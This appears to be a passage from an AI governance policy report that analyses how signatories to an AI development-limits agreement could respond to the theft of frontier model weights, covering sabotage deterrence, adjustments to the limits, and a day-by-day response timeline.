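Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran still had sites to bomb fifteen years after Stuxnet, which suggests that sabotage had delayed the programme without ending it. A delay may be enough for the parties if they use the time to repair software or negotiate.

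*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage more broadly, as a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, so it would disrupt the rival's project first. If every power expects this, none can count on winning a race. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the means range from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on the chips and energy supplies needed for training.

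Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, summarise the objections of several critics and answer them:

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed steps of escalation and inspections would reduce it.
- Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The reply is that even a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.
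- David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft with Scher, objects that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

The parties would draw the clearest line at AI research that runs without people. Claude doesn't yet do research that way at Anthropic, so a thief who only ran a current model would probably not cross it.

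These exchanges mostly concern a state that is developing its own model. Sabotage works less well against a thief. An attack on a training run can destroy months of work, but a stolen model is already finished, and the thief can load another copy after the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier development needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, but a thief that wanted only a few dozen agents could run them in an ordinary building.

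Still, destroying large data centres could stop a thief from competing with the signatories. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 20,000 H100s would cost $625 million, and under an embargo the thief might not be able to replace them. A government that expected to lose that much might decide not to steal a model.

If copies have spread to many owners, the parties have no suitable target for force. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's weights may be worse than having a rival superpower steal them. A superpower has data centres that others can threaten and interests to protect, whereas terrorists who download a model may have neither. Before considering force, the parties should therefore find out whether the thief has passed the weights on. An attack might also prompt the thief to publish them.

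Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. If so, perfect security could make war more likely, which is another reason to offer such countries access to AI by agreement.

### Holding, relaxing or suspending the limits

The parties also have to decide whether to change their own limits after the theft. If they keep the limits, they avoid the dangers of more powerful models and can still use their existing models for defence. The risk of keeping them depends on how quickly the thief improves the stolen model.

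The parties could instead relax the limits by an amount fixed in advance. Tripling the limit on training, for example, would allow about as much progress as a year of improvements in methods, at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. Because every signatory would know the maximum, none would have to guess how far the others meant to go. They should therefore be less likely to leave than if they had to argue about the right amount during a crisis.

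A fixed relaxation has two drawbacks. A government that wanted to resume research could let a friendly state steal its model and then claim the extra allowance. Repeated thefts could also raise the limit to the level the agreement was meant to prevent. To guard against both, the parties could allow only one relaxation, require an independent investigation first, and restrict the new models to defensive work.

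Suspending the limits would return the parties to a race, and once companies had restarted their largest projects, governments might find it very hard to stop them again. Suspension makes sense only if the thief is about to become dangerously powerful and the parties can't slow it by other means.

| Thief | Best policy for the limits | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal group | Hold | New models wouldn't take the stolen one away, and existing ones can help defenders |
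| Non-signatory state with few chips | Hold | It can't improve the model quickly, and an embargo keeps it short of chips |
| Non-signatory state with large data centres | Hold at first, then relax once if it is clearly pulling ahead | The first months cost little and show how fast it is moving |
| Major power outside the agreement with its own frontier developers | Suspend only if it won't join or slow down | It could outpace parties that stayed within fixed limits |
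| Signatory | Hold, with extra inspections of the thief | Relaxing the limits would give the thief more of what it stole for |

### From day 0 to day 120

Suppose that the parties have halted development at the level of their best models, and a non-signatory state with 20,000 H200s steals a copy of one. At the pace SemiAnalysis gives, the state's chips could run about 44,000 agents, though fewer on long tasks. Suppose also that the developer notices the theft the same day, which is optimistic, and that the state has the model running by day 14.

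| Day | Decision | Information needed | What the parties do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | What to shut down | Which files left, by what route, and whether the thief got the keys | Close the route and guard the remaining models and methods |
| 2 | What to tell the other signatories | Which model it is and whether the copy is complete | Report the loss and invite extra inspections |
| 7 | Who gets access for defence | What the model can do without its safeguards | Let software companies and operators of vital services use it |
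| 14 | Which response fits the thief | Who took the weights and how many chips they have | Close the state's cloud accounts |
| 30 | What to offer | Whether the state is running the model, and what it wants | Offer membership with inspections |
| 60 | Whether to apply pressure | Signs of further training, such as new staff and equipment | Impose sanctions and warn what would bring sabotage |
| 90 | Whether to use sabotage | Where the chips are, who else has copies, and how the state might retaliate | Disrupt the project only if it is building a much more dangerous model |
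| 120 | Whether to change the limits | How fast the model is improving and whether the other signatories are staying | Hold the limits and set a date for the next review |

This order puts easy, reversible measures first. The parties can take every step in the first week without knowing who the thief is, so a dispute about the evidence needn't delay those steps. Sanctions and sabotage require much stronger proof. If investigators still can't name the thief on day 14, the parties should keep working on defence and postpone any measure aimed at a particular state.

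By day 30 the state has to choose between accepting the offer and continuing alone. It might stall, since it gains from every month it runs the model freely. The parties should therefore set a deadline after which sanctions begin.

The decision on day 120 depends mainly on the state's pace. The table shows each side's progress in ECI points since the theft, assuming the state starts improving the model on day 14. "Full pace" is the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, and the relaxation allows 5 points.

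| Who is improving, and how | Day 120 | Day 365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State at half pace | 2 | 7 |
| State at full pace | 4 | 13 |
| State at three times full pace | 12 | 40 |
| Signatories that hold the limits | 0 | 0 |
| Signatories that relax the limits on day 120 | 0 | 5 |
| Signatories that suspend the limits on day 120 | 0 | 9 |

Half pace seems the most likely of the three for a state that has never trained a frontier model, and may even be too fast. At that pace, the state would be only 2 points ahead after 120 days, so the signatories could safely hold the limits for longer while they negotiated. If the state kept up that pace for a year, the relaxation would reduce its lead from 7 points to 2.

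If the state improved the model at full pace, it would still be ahead after a year even if the signatories suspended the limits on day 120. They would do better to slow the state down, by agreement if possible and by sabotage if it came close to fully automated research. At three times full pace, the state would be 5 points ahead by day 60, so the signatories couldn't wait until day 120. If the state kept the model private, they would have to estimate its pace from its purchases, its staff, reports from spies and the skill of its cyberattacks.

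If the thief were a criminal group, the steps for the first week would be the same but more urgent, because the group might soon sell or publish the weights. Most of the later steps would not apply, since a gang can't join the agreement, has no trade to restrict and probably has no data centre to sabotage. Police and cloud companies would do most of the work, by looking for suspicious accounts, seizing machines and arresting people. The contact lists that Wasil and colleagues recommend would be especially useful in this case. The signatories should ask the country where the gang operates to help, and treat a refusal as a sign that its government may want the weights for itself.

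If the thief has signed the agreement, it has already declared its large groups of chips, so inspectors would know where to look. Once the council orders a challenge inspection, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The thief could still send the stolen weights elsewhere over a network before the inspectors arrived. If they found the model, the council could demand extra monitoring, make the thief give up some of its chips, or call for sanctions. But under the later draft, the thief could veto the inspection if it were the United States or China.

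If a signatory stole the weights, the other parties should give it a chance to admit the theft, delete the model under supervision and accept closer inspection for several years. If it accepted, it would remain bound by the agreement's limits, and the victim would have some reason to stay in the agreement. If it refused and left, the remaining parties would face a state with data centres, its own researchers and a stolen model, and would have to follow the plan for a non-signatory from day 14 onwards.
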